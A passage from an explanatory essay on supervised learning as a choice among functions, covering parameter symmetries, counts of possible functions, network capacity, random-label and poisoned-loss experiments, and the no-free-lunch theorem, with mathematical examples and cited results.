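# Model spaces in supervised learning: how training picks one function out of all possible ones

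## Learning as a choice among possible functions

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to turn inputs into outputs from examples that come with the right answer. Spam filters and photo-sorting software are familiar products of it. Researchers often describe training as choosing one function from the enormous number of possible ways to assign outputs to inputs. A mechanical procedure makes this choice without deliberation, and theorists try to explain why it ends with that particular function.

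### The task, the examples and the score

In the task of deciding whether an image contains a cat, the *input* is an image, which a computer stores as a list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel, and the *output* is "yes" or "no". A *function* assigns one output to every possible input. For this task, it can be pictured as a table with a row for every image that a camera could produce, including those that look like television static, and an answer in each row. Two machines that give the same answer to every image compute the same function, even if they work differently inside. The *function space* of the task is the set of all such functions.

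Nobody can write out the table of right answers. What people have is a *training set*, perhaps a thousand images, each with a *label*, the right answer for that image. The *loss* is a number for how badly a candidate does on the training set. Write x₁ to xₙ for the training images, y₁ to yₙ for their labels, f for the candidate function and c for the penalty on a single answer. Then

L(f) = [c(f(x₁), y₁) + … + c(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

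In the simplest version, c is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a candidate that mislabels 30 of 1,000 images has a loss of 0.03. In practice, a network usually outputs a degree of confidence, and the penalty grows smoothly as that confidence moves away from the label, because the usual search method needs small improvements to lower the loss.

A candidate that gets every training example right is a *fitting model*. A table with the right answers for the thousand training images and "no" in every other row is a fitting model with a loss of zero, but it is useless as a cat detector. The aim is to *generalise*, which means giving the right outputs for inputs outside the training set. To measure this, practitioners hold back some labelled images as a *test set* and count the model's errors on them after training. The test set is also a sample, so a good test score is evidence about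 images of the same kind but little evidence about the rest of the table.

### A problem, a space and a solution

Rafael Harth (2020), in *Inner Alignment*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, reduces deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) to three steps: choose a problem, decide on a space of possible solutions, and find a good solution in that space. He uses these steps to introduce his main subject, which is whether a trained system ends up with the objective that its programmers scored it on. For the cat task, each function from images to yes or no is one solution. Harth calls such a solution a *model* and says that most models in the space are "utter nonsense". The space is far too large to try every model, so the third step needs a search method. The usual one is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which starts from a model that is probably terrible and moves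 in small steps to better ones. Each model is a black box in the sense that the programmer sees only its score, not how it arrives at its answers.

Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* gives a parallel account in terms closer to learning theory. She describes machine learning as searching over programs instead of writing one by hand. Her example is noughts and crosses. Even someone who plays badly can specify that a program for playing the game must take the moves so far and return a legal next move. That template defines a *search space*, and each way of completing it is a *candidate model*. One could, in principle, play all the candidates against each other and keep the winner.

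Besides the space, Cotra lists a training dataset, a *performance metric* that scores a candidate on each example, and an *optimization algorithm* that determines how to search the candidates. Harth includes the data and the score in his third step. Cotra's list makes it easier to see where the programmer specifies what the model should learn, since the same space and search would produce a dog detector if the labels marked dogs.

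Cotra also shows how a template can define a space with infinitely many members. In linear regression the template is y = ax + b, where x might be the day's temperature and y the sales of ice cream. The letters a and b are blanks, and each pair of numbers that fills them, such as 24.578 and 3.87, gives one candidate. A neural network is a larger template of this kind. The small one she draws takes three numbers as input, outputs two and has ten blanks. The largest in regular use when she wrote, in 2021, had hundreds of billions of blanks. The numbers that fill the blanks are the network's *weights*, and the set of all ways to fill them is its *weight space*. *Model space* is the set of candidates among which training chooses. In the widest sense it is function space, which contains every conceivable table of answers, but in practice it is weight space, because training changes only the weights.

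### Function, weights and procedure

This literature uses the word "model" in several senses. Harth first describes a model as a set of rules, then as a function, and later writes that the possible models are typically sets of weights for a neural network. CeSIA's *Inner Alignment*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre that reuses Harth's drawings, describes the search space as the set of algorithms that a network's parameters can encode. Functions, weights and algorithms are different kinds of thing, so a statement such as "most models are bad" can be true of one and false of another.

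A network small enough to check by hand keeps them apart. Shrink the image to two pixels, p and q, each either 0 (light) or 1 (dark). Two pixels cannot show a cat, so let the right answer be 1 when exactly one pixel is dark and 0 otherwise. The function is then a table of four rows: the images (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) get the answers 0, 1, 1, 0. The network has two *hidden neurons*, h₁ and h₂, which stand between the input and the output. Each forms a weighted sum of the pixels, adds a constant, and replaces the result by zero if it is negative, an operation with the name ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂. Eight numbers fix the whole computation: four weights on the way in, two constants, and two weights on the way out. (Strictly, the constants are not weights, but here as elsewhere the word covers every adjustable number.)

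| Setting | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(p − q) | ReLU(q − p) | h₁ + h₂ |
| A, neurons swapped | ReLU(q − p) | ReLU(p − q) | h₁ + h₂ |
| A, h₁ rescaled | ReLU(2p − 2q) | ReLU(q − p) | ½h₁ + h₂ |
| B | ReLU(p + q) | ReLU(p + q − 1) | h₁ − 2h₂ |

All four settings give 0, 1, 1, 0. They are four points in weight space and one function.

Swapping neurons and rescaling weights also leave the function unchanged in large networks. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes, called parameter symmetries. Swapping has no effect because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Rescaling has no effect because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c is cancelled by dividing its outgoing weights by c. For a layer of d neurons, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward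 ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives d! orderings (d × (d − 1) × … × 1) and a free positive factor for each neuron. The orderings exist whatever operation the neurons apply, but the free factors depend on the shape of ReLU and disappear with an S-shaped curve such as the sigmoid.

Since c can be any positive number, infinitely many weight settings compute each function a ReLU network can compute. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of orderings alone at 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons and at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. For comparison, its upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸².

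The activity inside a network can change a great deal without changing the function the network computes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) examines which inputs produce similar patterns of activity in the hidden neurons. It presents networks that compute exactly the same function but whose patterns of similarity are nearly uncorrelated. One method it uses is to add a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, which adds hidden activity without affecting the output.

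No swap or rescaling turns setting A into setting B. Setting A compares the pixels, with h₁ responding when the first is darker and h₂ when the second is. Setting B adds up the darkness and subtracts once the total passes one. Both give the same outputs on the four black-and-white images, but if grey pixels are allowed, they can disagree. For the image (½, ½), A gives 0 and B gives 1. On this larger set of inputs, A and B are different functions that agree on the original four images. A claim that two settings compute the same function must therefore specify the set of inputs. Theiss and colleagues found the same kind of difference in networks they trained on this task, known as XOR. Gradient descent from random starts produced six distinct two-neuron networks in two families, and the families compute different functions away from the four training points.

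Addition on a clock face is a larger case in which every input can still be listed. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, and the networks reached perfect accuracy. The paper describes two procedures in detail, both of which begin by placing each number at a point on a circle. The "Clock" procedure adds the two angles and reads off the total, which requires multiplication. The "Pizza" procedure takes the midpoint between the two points and determines which slice of the disc it lies in. This needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

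When the two points lie nearly opposite each other, their midpoint falls close to the centre, where the slices meet and are hard to tell apart. A network that uses midpoints should therefore be less confident for some differences between the two numbers than for others. Zhong and colleagues tested this and found the pattern in a transformer whose attention (the component that sets how much each input counts) they had held constant, but not in a standard transformer. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The two networks therefore compute the same function if the output is defined as the final answer, but different functions if it is defined as the scores used to choose that answer.

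Researchers disagree about whether the two circuits follow different procedures. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) grant that the circuits can differ in detail but treat both as versions of one abstract algorithm, in which each neuron responds to a group of similar numbers and the network finds the answer where several groupings overlap. They compare it to breadth-first search, which is the same method whether the programmer stores the pending items in a linked list or a queue. In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons together across hundreds of trained circuits and concluded that both designs implement the same algorithm with equivalent internal representations.

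This disagreement is partly about the networks and partly about how finely to describe them. We can compare two functions by checking their tables row by row, but there is no agreed standard for when two procedures are the same. Some cases are clear, though. A look-up table with 3,481 entries gives the same answers as a program that adds two numbers, divides the sum by 59 and keeps the remainder, but hardly anyone would call them the same procedure. A reader made this point in the comments on *Inner Alignment*. Harth had written that some neural networks must implement search algorithms, since neural networks can approximate any function. The reader replied that a large enough look-up table can also approximate any function but does no searching, and Harth agreed and rewrote the passage.

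The loss depends on the model only through its outputs f(x₁) to f(xₙ), not through the weights or steps that produced them. Weight settings that compute the same function therefore have the same loss on every training set, and labelled examples cannot distinguish them. Many programmers add a penalty on the size of the weights, which can distinguish them, but that preference comes from the programmer rather than the data.

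### What the framing leaves out

This framing describes learning as selecting a function from a fixed space by adjusting parameters. It takes as given the template that someone has to design before the search begins, and it does not describe programs that a person writes line by line. Harth conceded in the comments that he had wrongly equated search in a large parametrised space with all of machine learning. He added that the description fits most of the field as of 2020, but not its work before 2000 and perhaps not its future work.

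Many working systems combine trained networks with other algorithms. Cotra cites AlphaGo, a Go-playing program in which a trained network proposes moves and a hand-written search algorithm improves on them. Cotra also cites self-driving cars, most of which use a network to recognise objects and other algorithms to plan the route. Linear regression has a parametrised space but needs no search, because a formula gives the best a and b directly. Practitioners training neural networks often run SGD several times and keep the best result, or combine models from different points in a run, so describing training as one run that ends at one point is a simplification.

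Describing learning as a choice among possible functions fits a neural network that learns from labelled images well, and it turns the vague question of why training works into more specific ones. How large is the space of functions, and how much of it would be good at finding cats? What determines the choice, since the design of the network and the method of search might each favour some functions over others? If many functions fit the training set equally well, as they would if every cat in it were white, what does the choice leave open?

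## How many functions there are and how many a network can compute

If a function is a table with one answer for each possible input, counting functions means counting the ways to fill in the table. Suppose the task has C possible labels. The first row can hold any of the C labels. So can the second, whatever stands in the first, which makes C × C ways to fill two rows and C × C × C ways to fill three. A task with N possible inputs has N rows, so the number of functions is

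C^N

or C multiplied by itself N times. The count includes every table, sensible or not. It is finite for digital images, because a computer stores each pixel as one of a limited number of values.

### From four pixels to a photograph

There are N = 2^k possible images of k black-or-white pixels, so there are 2^(2^k) yes/no functions on them. Two pixels give four images and 16 functions, one of which is XOR. Four pixels in a two-by-two square give 16 images and 2^16 = 65,536 functions, few enough for a computer to list almost instantly.

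| Black-or-white pixels | Possible images | Yes/no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 9 | 512 | about 1.3 × 10^154 |

Each extra pixel doubles the number of images and so squares the number of functions. With nine pixels, a three-by-three square, there are far more functions than atoms in the observable universe.

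MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. In pure black and white there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. (The originals have 256 shades of grey, which raises the number to about 10^1,888.) A digit classifier assigns one of ten labels to each image, so even in black and white the function space has 10^(2^784) members, which is a 1 followed by about 10^236 zeros.

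Many image classifiers take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has three eight-bit numbers, one each for red, green and blue. An image therefore takes up 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits, and there are 2^1,204,224 possible images, a number with 362,508 digits. There are 2^(2^1,204,224) ways to sort them into cats and non-cats.

Harth gave a much smaller number in his explainer, where he wrote that the space of models for the cat task might contain over 10^1,000,000 candidates. A commenter asked why the space was so small. An image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel has 2^24,000,000 versions, so there are 2^(2^24,000,000) ways to label them all. The images alone outnumber Harth's candidates. Harth replied that he only needed to show that nobody could try every candidate, so he had made up a large number that he knew was not an overestimate. He also thought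 that avoiding an exponent on top of an exponent was better for teaching.

His sentence is true because he wrote "over", but the figure fits the number of weight settings in a small network better than the number of possible functions. Images of just 22 black-or-white pixels already have more than 10^1,000,000 yes/no functions. A network with about 104,000 weights of 32 bits each has about that many possible weight settings.

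*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay from the AI Optimists blog, applies the same formula to a task without images: a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998, so the function space has 19,999^100,000,000 members, about 10^430,100,828. The training set contained 992 problems. A function that fits it perfectly must give the right answers in those 992 rows but can give any answer in the others. About 10^430,096,561 functions do this, including addition. In general, n training examples leave C^(N − n) functions that fit them.

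### The ceiling for a fixed network

A network cannot compute most of these functions, because it has a limited number of weights. If it has P weights of b bits each, the weights have 2^(Pb) possible settings, and each setting gives one function. The network can therefore compute at most 2^(Pb) functions, regardless of its design or how long it is trained.

For very small tasks, this ceiling is higher than the number of possible functions, so it rules none of them out. The XOR network has eight adjustable numbers, which at 32 bits each have 2^256 settings, but there are only 16 functions to compute. For photographs, the function space is far larger than the ceiling. ResNet50 has about 25.6 million weights, which at 32 bits each have 2^819,200,000 settings, or about 10^(247 million). ImageNet, the photo collection on which researchers commonly train it, has 1,000 classes, so the function space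 has 1,000^(2^1,204,224) members. As a power of ten, the number of settings has an exponent nine digits long, while the number of functions has an exponent more than 362,000 digits long.

A network can compute fewer functions than it has weight settings, because reordering its neurons changes the weights but not the function. ResNet50 has about 10^(247 million) weight settings, and its neurons can be ordered in 10^55,109 ways, so allowing for these reorderings lowers the exponent by only 55,109. Even a trillion 32-bit weights would be far too few to compute every yes/no function on 784-pixel black-and-white images of digits. They hold 32 trillion bits, and the network would need at least 2^784.

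The limit on how many functions a network can compute is much less restrictive if we consider only its outputs on the training images. A set of n images has C^n possible labellings into C classes, so a network that can produce all of them needs at least n × log₂C bits. For ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images and 1,000 classes, that is about 12.8 million bits, less than 2% of the 819.2 million bits in ResNet50's weights. A network may therefore have room for every possible labelling of its training set even if it can compute almost none of the possible functions.

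One might suspect that the limit comes only from rounding the weights to 32 bits. Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks*, define a network's *capacity* as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it can compute, and their bounds hold even for infinitely precise weights. They study neurons that output 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Such a neuron separates the inputs with a flat cut: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three. A standard result limits the number of ways to divide m points in n dimensions with a flat cut to

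2 × [(m−1 choose 0) + (m−1 choose 1) + … + (m−1 choose n)]

where "m−1 choose j" is the number of ways to pick j things out of m−1. With two pixels there are four points and the bound is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The neuron can compute 14 of the 16 functions, and the two it misses are XOR and its opposite, because no straight line separates one diagonal of a square from the other. With four pixels the bound is 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455 + 1,365) = 3,882, less than 6% of the 65,536 functions. Extra decimal places in the weights only move the cut slightly, and on a finite set of points most such moves change no answers.

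For a network of several layers with n₁, n₂, … neurons, Baldi and Vershynin show that the capacity is at most the sum of min(n₁, …, nₖ) × nₖ × nₖ₊₁ over the layers, and at least a constant fraction of that sum. The formula includes a minimum because a narrow layer limits what later layers receive: p on/off neurons can pass on only 2^p different patterns, regardless of the number of inputs. A network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and one output has a capacity of at most about 315 million bits, while the space of all yes/no functions on its inputs would take 2^784 bits.

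Researchers can exhaustively check how many functions a network learns in practice only on tiny tasks. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports a test of 64 small recurrent networks, whose neurons feed signals back to one another, on all 256 yes/no functions of three bits. A few networks learned many functions perfectly, and a large majority learned almost none. Every network learned the two constant functions, "always 0" and "always 1", but only a small fraction learned most of the others. Some of these failures may be due to training rather than wiring, since training may not find the weights that would compute a function even when they exist. Most networks reached high accuracy on most functions, so a network that cannot compute a function exactly may still come close.

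### Universal approximation

Textbooks often state that neural networks can approximate any function, which is compatible with a ceiling that excludes nearly all functions because the theorems behind the statement put no limit on the network's size. The theorems concern continuous functions, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. For any such function on a bounded region, and any margin of error, some network with one hidden layer stays within that margin. A smaller margin or a more jagged function may require more neurons in that layer.

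The ceiling of 2^(Pb) applies to a network of one given size. No single network can compute every function, which is consistent with there being a large enough network for each one. In the same way, any whole number fits on a long enough strip of paper, though no strip is long enough for all of them.

Baldi and Vershynin point out that a network of threshold neurons can compute any yes/no function of n black-or-white pixels if it has 2^n hidden neurons. The network works as a look-up table, with one hidden neuron for each possible image. For example, the neuron for the four-pixel image 1, 0, 1, 0 adds the first and third pixels, subtracts the second and fourth, and fires when the total reaches 2, which happens only for that image. The output neuron fires if any of the hidden neurons for "yes" images has fired. This construction needs 16 hidden neurons for four pixels, but 2^784, or about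 10^236, for a 28 × 28 image.

A continuous function can still assign any answers to digital images, because the images are separate points and a continuous function can take any values at separate points. But if neighbouring images get unrelated answers, the function has to rise and fall an enormous number of times between them, and the network needs enough neurons to reproduce those changes.

### Room for any labels on the training set

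Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that 2n + d weights are enough for a network to produce any chosen outputs on n given examples, where d is the number of values in each input. This result is narrower than the approximation theorems because it covers only the given examples. Their proof shows how to set the weights.

The first d weights are chosen to turn each training input into a different number. We sort the inputs by this number and give each its own ReLU neuron, which stays at zero until the number passes a threshold just below that input's value. The neurons therefore switch on one after another as the number increases. For example, three inputs might have the values 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and desired outputs 1, 0 and 1. At the first input only the first neuron is active, with a value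 of 0.5, so an outgoing weight of 2 gives the output 1. At the second input this neuron contributes 3, and the second neuron, also at 0.5, needs a weight of −6 to bring the output down to 0. At the third input the first two neurons contribute 5 − 9 = −4, so the third needs a weight of 10. Each new weight corrects one output without changing the earlier ones, so the procedure works for any list of desired outputs.

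CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each. A network built by this recipe with 103,072 weights can reproduce any labelling of them. Networks in common use in 2016 had over ten times as many weights.

Knowing how to set weights by hand doesn't tell us whether ordinary training would find such weights. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the label of every training image with a random one and then training standard networks with SGD, without changing the training settings. Random labels have no connection with the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. The table gives their results on CIFAR10 without the usual aids to generalisation, such as penalties on large weights. With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, where guessing would score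 10%. An "MLP", or multi-layer perceptron, is a plain network of fully connected layers.

| Network | Weights | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
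| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, the larger Inception V3 network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels and scored 0.11% on the test set, where guessing scores 0.1%. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. Networks also fitted the training set when the researchers replaced the images with random noise. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

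The result drew attention because it undercut the standard explanation of why training works. Learning theorists had long argued that a good training score carries over to new data if the set of available models is too limited to fit arbitrary labels. One measure of how flexible a set is, *Rademacher complexity*, is roughly how well the best available model can match random labels in a yes/no task, averaged over many random labellings. It is near 0 for a very limited set of models and 1 for a set that can match any labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it must be close to 1 for many of these networks, which leaves the theory with no useful guarantee about new data. Yet the same networks did well on new images when they were trained on the true labels.

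Researchers are still discussing the problem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates it this way: if the networks had been limited to a simple set of models, their training error on random labels should have been high, but it was low. The paper concludes that the learning algorithm generalises well even though its set of models is not simple. Penalties do not restore the old explanation either, since Inception V3 with two penalties switched on still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR10 when it had a penalty on large weights.

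Networks that memorise random labels may still learn something useful about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on randomly labelled images and then on fresh images. The first stage helped the second in some conditions and hurt it in others. The paper attributes the harm to later layers that had become too specialised.

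### Models that fit the training set and fail elsewhere

The random-label experiment makes it easy to construct a model that fits the training set but gives wrong answers on other images. One can train a network on the original training images with their true labels and a second set of images with wrong labels. If the network can fit any labelling of both sets, it can fit this one, and it will then label the original training set perfectly and the second set wrongly. The experiment does not directly produce such a model, because a network that has memorised random labels does not fit the true ones.

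Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used this idea to look for bad models near the ones that training normally finds. They "poisoned" the loss by adding a term that rewards wrong answers. If p is the probability that the network assigns to the true label of an image, the poisoned loss is

(1 − β) × [average of −log p over the training set] + β × [average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set]

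The first part is the usual loss on the training images, and it falls to zero as the probability the network assigns to their correct labels approaches one. The second part falls to zero as the probability it assigns to the true labels of the poison images approaches zero. The factor β sets the balance between the two parts. The poison images come from the same source as the training images but are not among them, so a flexible enough network can bring both parts close to zero.

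The best-known result comes from a toy problem, the "Swiss roll", which involves separating two classes of points that wind around each other in a spiral. The researchers trained a network with ordinary SGD and saved its weights after every tenth pass through the data. They then searched from each saved point using the poisoned loss, and every time they found a bad model nearby. These models had near-perfect accuracy on the training set but less than 53% on the test set, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training also ended with perfect training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 98.5%.

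In drawings of the two kinds of solution, the ordinary network's boundary lies well away from the training points. The poisoned network has many training points on small "islands" of the right class, surrounded by the wrong one, so it misclassifies a new point that lands just off an island.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger network, ResNet-18, and photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which includes 531,000 extra images that could serve as poison. With the same network, starting weights and training settings, ordinary training reached 97.1% on the test set and poisoned training reached 28.2%, while both scored 100% on the training set. The poisoned network still scored well above the 10% that guessing among ten digits would give, so the poisoning did not remove everything the network had learned about digits. *Counting arguments provide no evidence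 for AI doom* cites the experiment as evidence that deep networks can represent functions that fail to generalise, but it describes the poisoned models as no better than chance, which is true for the spiral but not for the house numbers.

Huang and colleagues also showed that models with similar numbers of weights can perform very differently on new images. They trained a neural network with 269,722 weights and a linear model with 298,369 on CIFAR10. Both fitted all the training images, but the network scored 92% on the test set and the linear model 49%, even though the linear model has the higher ceiling of 2^(Pb).

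Poisoned training rewards wrong answers, but Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) reached bad models without such a reward in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some of the pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained a network until it had memorised them all. Then they trained the same network on the original images with the true labels and the normal loss. On CIFAR10, a ResNet18 pretrained this way reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 56.0% on the test set, against 84.8% on the test set for one that started from random weights. For other combinations of network and dataset, the drop in test accuracy was as high as 40%.

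The damage depended on using plain SGD. When Liu and colleagues added two common aids, a penalty on large weights and randomly cropped and flipped copies of the training images, the network reached 94.2% from the bad start and 94.7% from the ordinary one. Normal training from an unusual starting point can therefore reach models that fit the training data but do badly on new data, though standard practice mostly avoids them.

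Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) later extended the poisoning experiment to other data in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They trained networks on several thousand images from MNIST or CIFAR10, together with extra images that had wrong labels. The resulting models fitted the correctly labelled images but did poorly on new ones. Like Scherlis and Belrose (2025) in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, they found that such models occupy less volume in weight space than ordinary ones, which may help explain why training seldom finds them.

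Fan and colleagues also compared models trained without any wrong labels. A plain network trained on only 60 MNIST digits scored 67.5% on the test set. The same kind of network scored 97.7% after training on all 60,000 digits, which include the 60, so it fits those too. Training on the 60 digits could therefore in principle find either model, but in these experiments it always found the worse kind.

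## Why almost every function is useless

Harth's remark that most models in the space are "utter nonsense" could mean that they are useless for a particular task or useless for any purpose. A function is *useless for a task* if it is right about as often as guessing, which is half the time for a yes/no task and one time in C for a task with C labels. A function is *useless for any purpose* if it does no better than guessing on any task a person could state. A function that fails at one task may still succeed at another, because every function perfectly matches some labelling. Even a table of gibberish scores 100% if its own entries are the labels.

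### Scores on a single task

In a *uniform draw*, every function has the same chance. One way to make such a draw is to roll a fair C-sided die for each row of the table. Whatever the right label for a test image is, the die lands on it with chance 1/C, and the result in one row has no bearing on any other. The number of right answers therefore behaves like the number of sixes in a long series of rolls and stays close to its average. The Chernoff bound, a standard result about independent trials, limits how often it strays:

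share of functions that score at least a ≤ exp(−n × D(a‖p))

Here n is the number of test images, p = 1/C is the chance of getting any one of them right, a is a score above p (0.5 means half right), and exp(x) is e to the power x. D(a‖p) measures how far the score lies from chance:

D(a‖p) = a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. D is zero when a equals p and grows as a rises above it.

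An example shows how the proof works. Suppose there are 10,000 test images in ten classes, so p = 0.1, and we want to know what share s of all functions get at least half of them right. We give every function one point and multiply its points by 9 for each image it gets right. A single image multiplies the points by 9 with chance 0.1 and by 1 with chance 0.9, which averages 1.8. The rows are independent, so the average over all functions is 1.8^10,000 points. A function with at least 5,000 right answers has at least 9^5,000 = 3^10,000 points, so these functions contribute at least s × 3^10,000 to the average. Hence s is at most (1.8/3)^10,000 = 0.6^10,000, which is below 10^−2,218. The multiplier 9 gives the tightest limit here. In general the best multiplier is a(1 − p)/(p(1 − a)), and the same argument with that multiplier gives the formula above.

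| Score on 10,000 ten-class images | Share of functions that reach it |
|---|---|
| at least 12% | below 10^−9 |
| at least 15% | below 10^−53 |
| at least 20% | below 10^−192 |
| at least 50% | below 10^−2,218 |
| at least 90% | below 10^−7,633 |

Good functions are this rare only when there are many rows to get right. Of the 65,536 yes/no functions on four pixels, 2,517 (nearly 4%) match any given target in at least 12 of the 16 rows. A yes/no function that scores far below 50% would also be useful, since one could reverse its answers, but such functions are exactly as rare as those that score equally far above 50%.

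### Tables without a pattern

We can cover all purposes at once by counting descriptions instead of right answers. A description of a function is a string of bits, such as a computer program, from which a machine can rebuild the whole table. A function's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest such program in some fixed programming language. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 strings shorter than k bits, and each describes at most one function, so fewer than 2^k functions have a description that short.

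A function that answers yes or no for each of N inputs can be written as a table of N bits, so there are 2^N such functions. Almost all of them are patternless, with no description much shorter than the table itself. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show that a function drawn uniformly at random has at most a 2^(1−k) chance of having a description at least k bits shorter than its table. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, the table has 2^784 bits, and fewer than one function in 10^300 has a description that saves even 1,000 of them. Changing the programming language changes which functions have short descriptions, but no language has more than 2^m − 1 descriptions shorter than m bits.

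A patternless table is useless for any purpose if every purpose has a description of manageable length, and this can be made exact. Consider all tasks with descriptions shorter than a trillion bits. That is enough to include any task whose right answers a network with 30 billion 32-bit weights could compute. There are fewer than 2^(10^12) of these tasks. For each one, by the Chernoff bound, the share of functions that agree with it in at least 51% of the rows is at most exp(−0.0002 × N). Adding up these shares gives at most

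2^(10^12) × exp(−0.0002 × N)

With N = 2^784, this is a decimal that starts with more than 10^231 zeros, so almost every function is close to chance on all of these tasks at once. The calculation gives every row equal weight, including the rows for static. The result still holds if only images of real digits count, as long as the number of those images is several thousand times the number of bits in the descriptions.

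Patternless tables are well known to be useful as secret keys, because nobody can guess their entries. But a key's entries don't have to predict anything correctly, and almost any other table would work as well.

### Fitting the training set does not help

Training keeps only the functions that fit the examples, which removes nearly all of the function space. On average, the remaining functions do no better than guessing on new images. In the four-pixel task, 12 labelled images fix 12 of the 16 rows, and the other four rows can hold any of 2^4 = 16 combinations of answers. One of the 16 fitting functions gets all four remaining images right, four get three right, six get two, four get one, and one gets none. The average is two out of four, or 50%.

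Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland state the general version in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). Of the C^(N−m) functions from N inputs to C labels that fit m training examples, exactly C^(N−m−1) give any one unseen input a particular label. Their example is an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. It sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) that fit these three examples. Most people would guess that the unknown function sends 0 to 0, but only one in nineteen of the functions that fit does so.

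The Chernoff calculation therefore applies unchanged after training. A function drawn uniformly from those that fit all 60,000 MNIST training digits still has a chance below 10^−2,200 of getting half of 10,000 new digits right. Drawing repeatedly until a function also passed a test would not help. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the function's answers on all other inputs would still be uniformly random, because the test only fixes more rows.

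In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of learner on yes/no functions of seven bits. They gave it the answers for 64 of the 128 inputs and drew a function uniformly at random from the 2^64 that fit. The learner did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The same counting works if the candidate is fixed and the target varies. Suppose a learning method is trained on the 12 labelled four-pixel images and predicts labels for the remaining four. Sixteen targets are consistent with the training examples. All four predictions are correct for one of these targets, exactly three are correct for four of them, and so on. Averaged over all 16 targets, the score is 50% whatever the method predicts.

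Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general form of this result, called the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Loosely speaking, for any two learning methods A and B, A makes fewer errors on unseen inputs for as many targets as B does. In cross-validation, a practitioner holds back part of the training data, tries several learning methods on the rest and picks the one that does best on the part held back. Under the theorem, this procedure ties with the seemingly perverse "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that does worst.

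*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the tie with a prediction task small enough to check every method. Someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods. Each method is right every time in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history.

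The theorem depends on several premises:

- Only errors on inputs outside the training set count. If training inputs counted too, a method that remembered its examples would beat one that ignored them.
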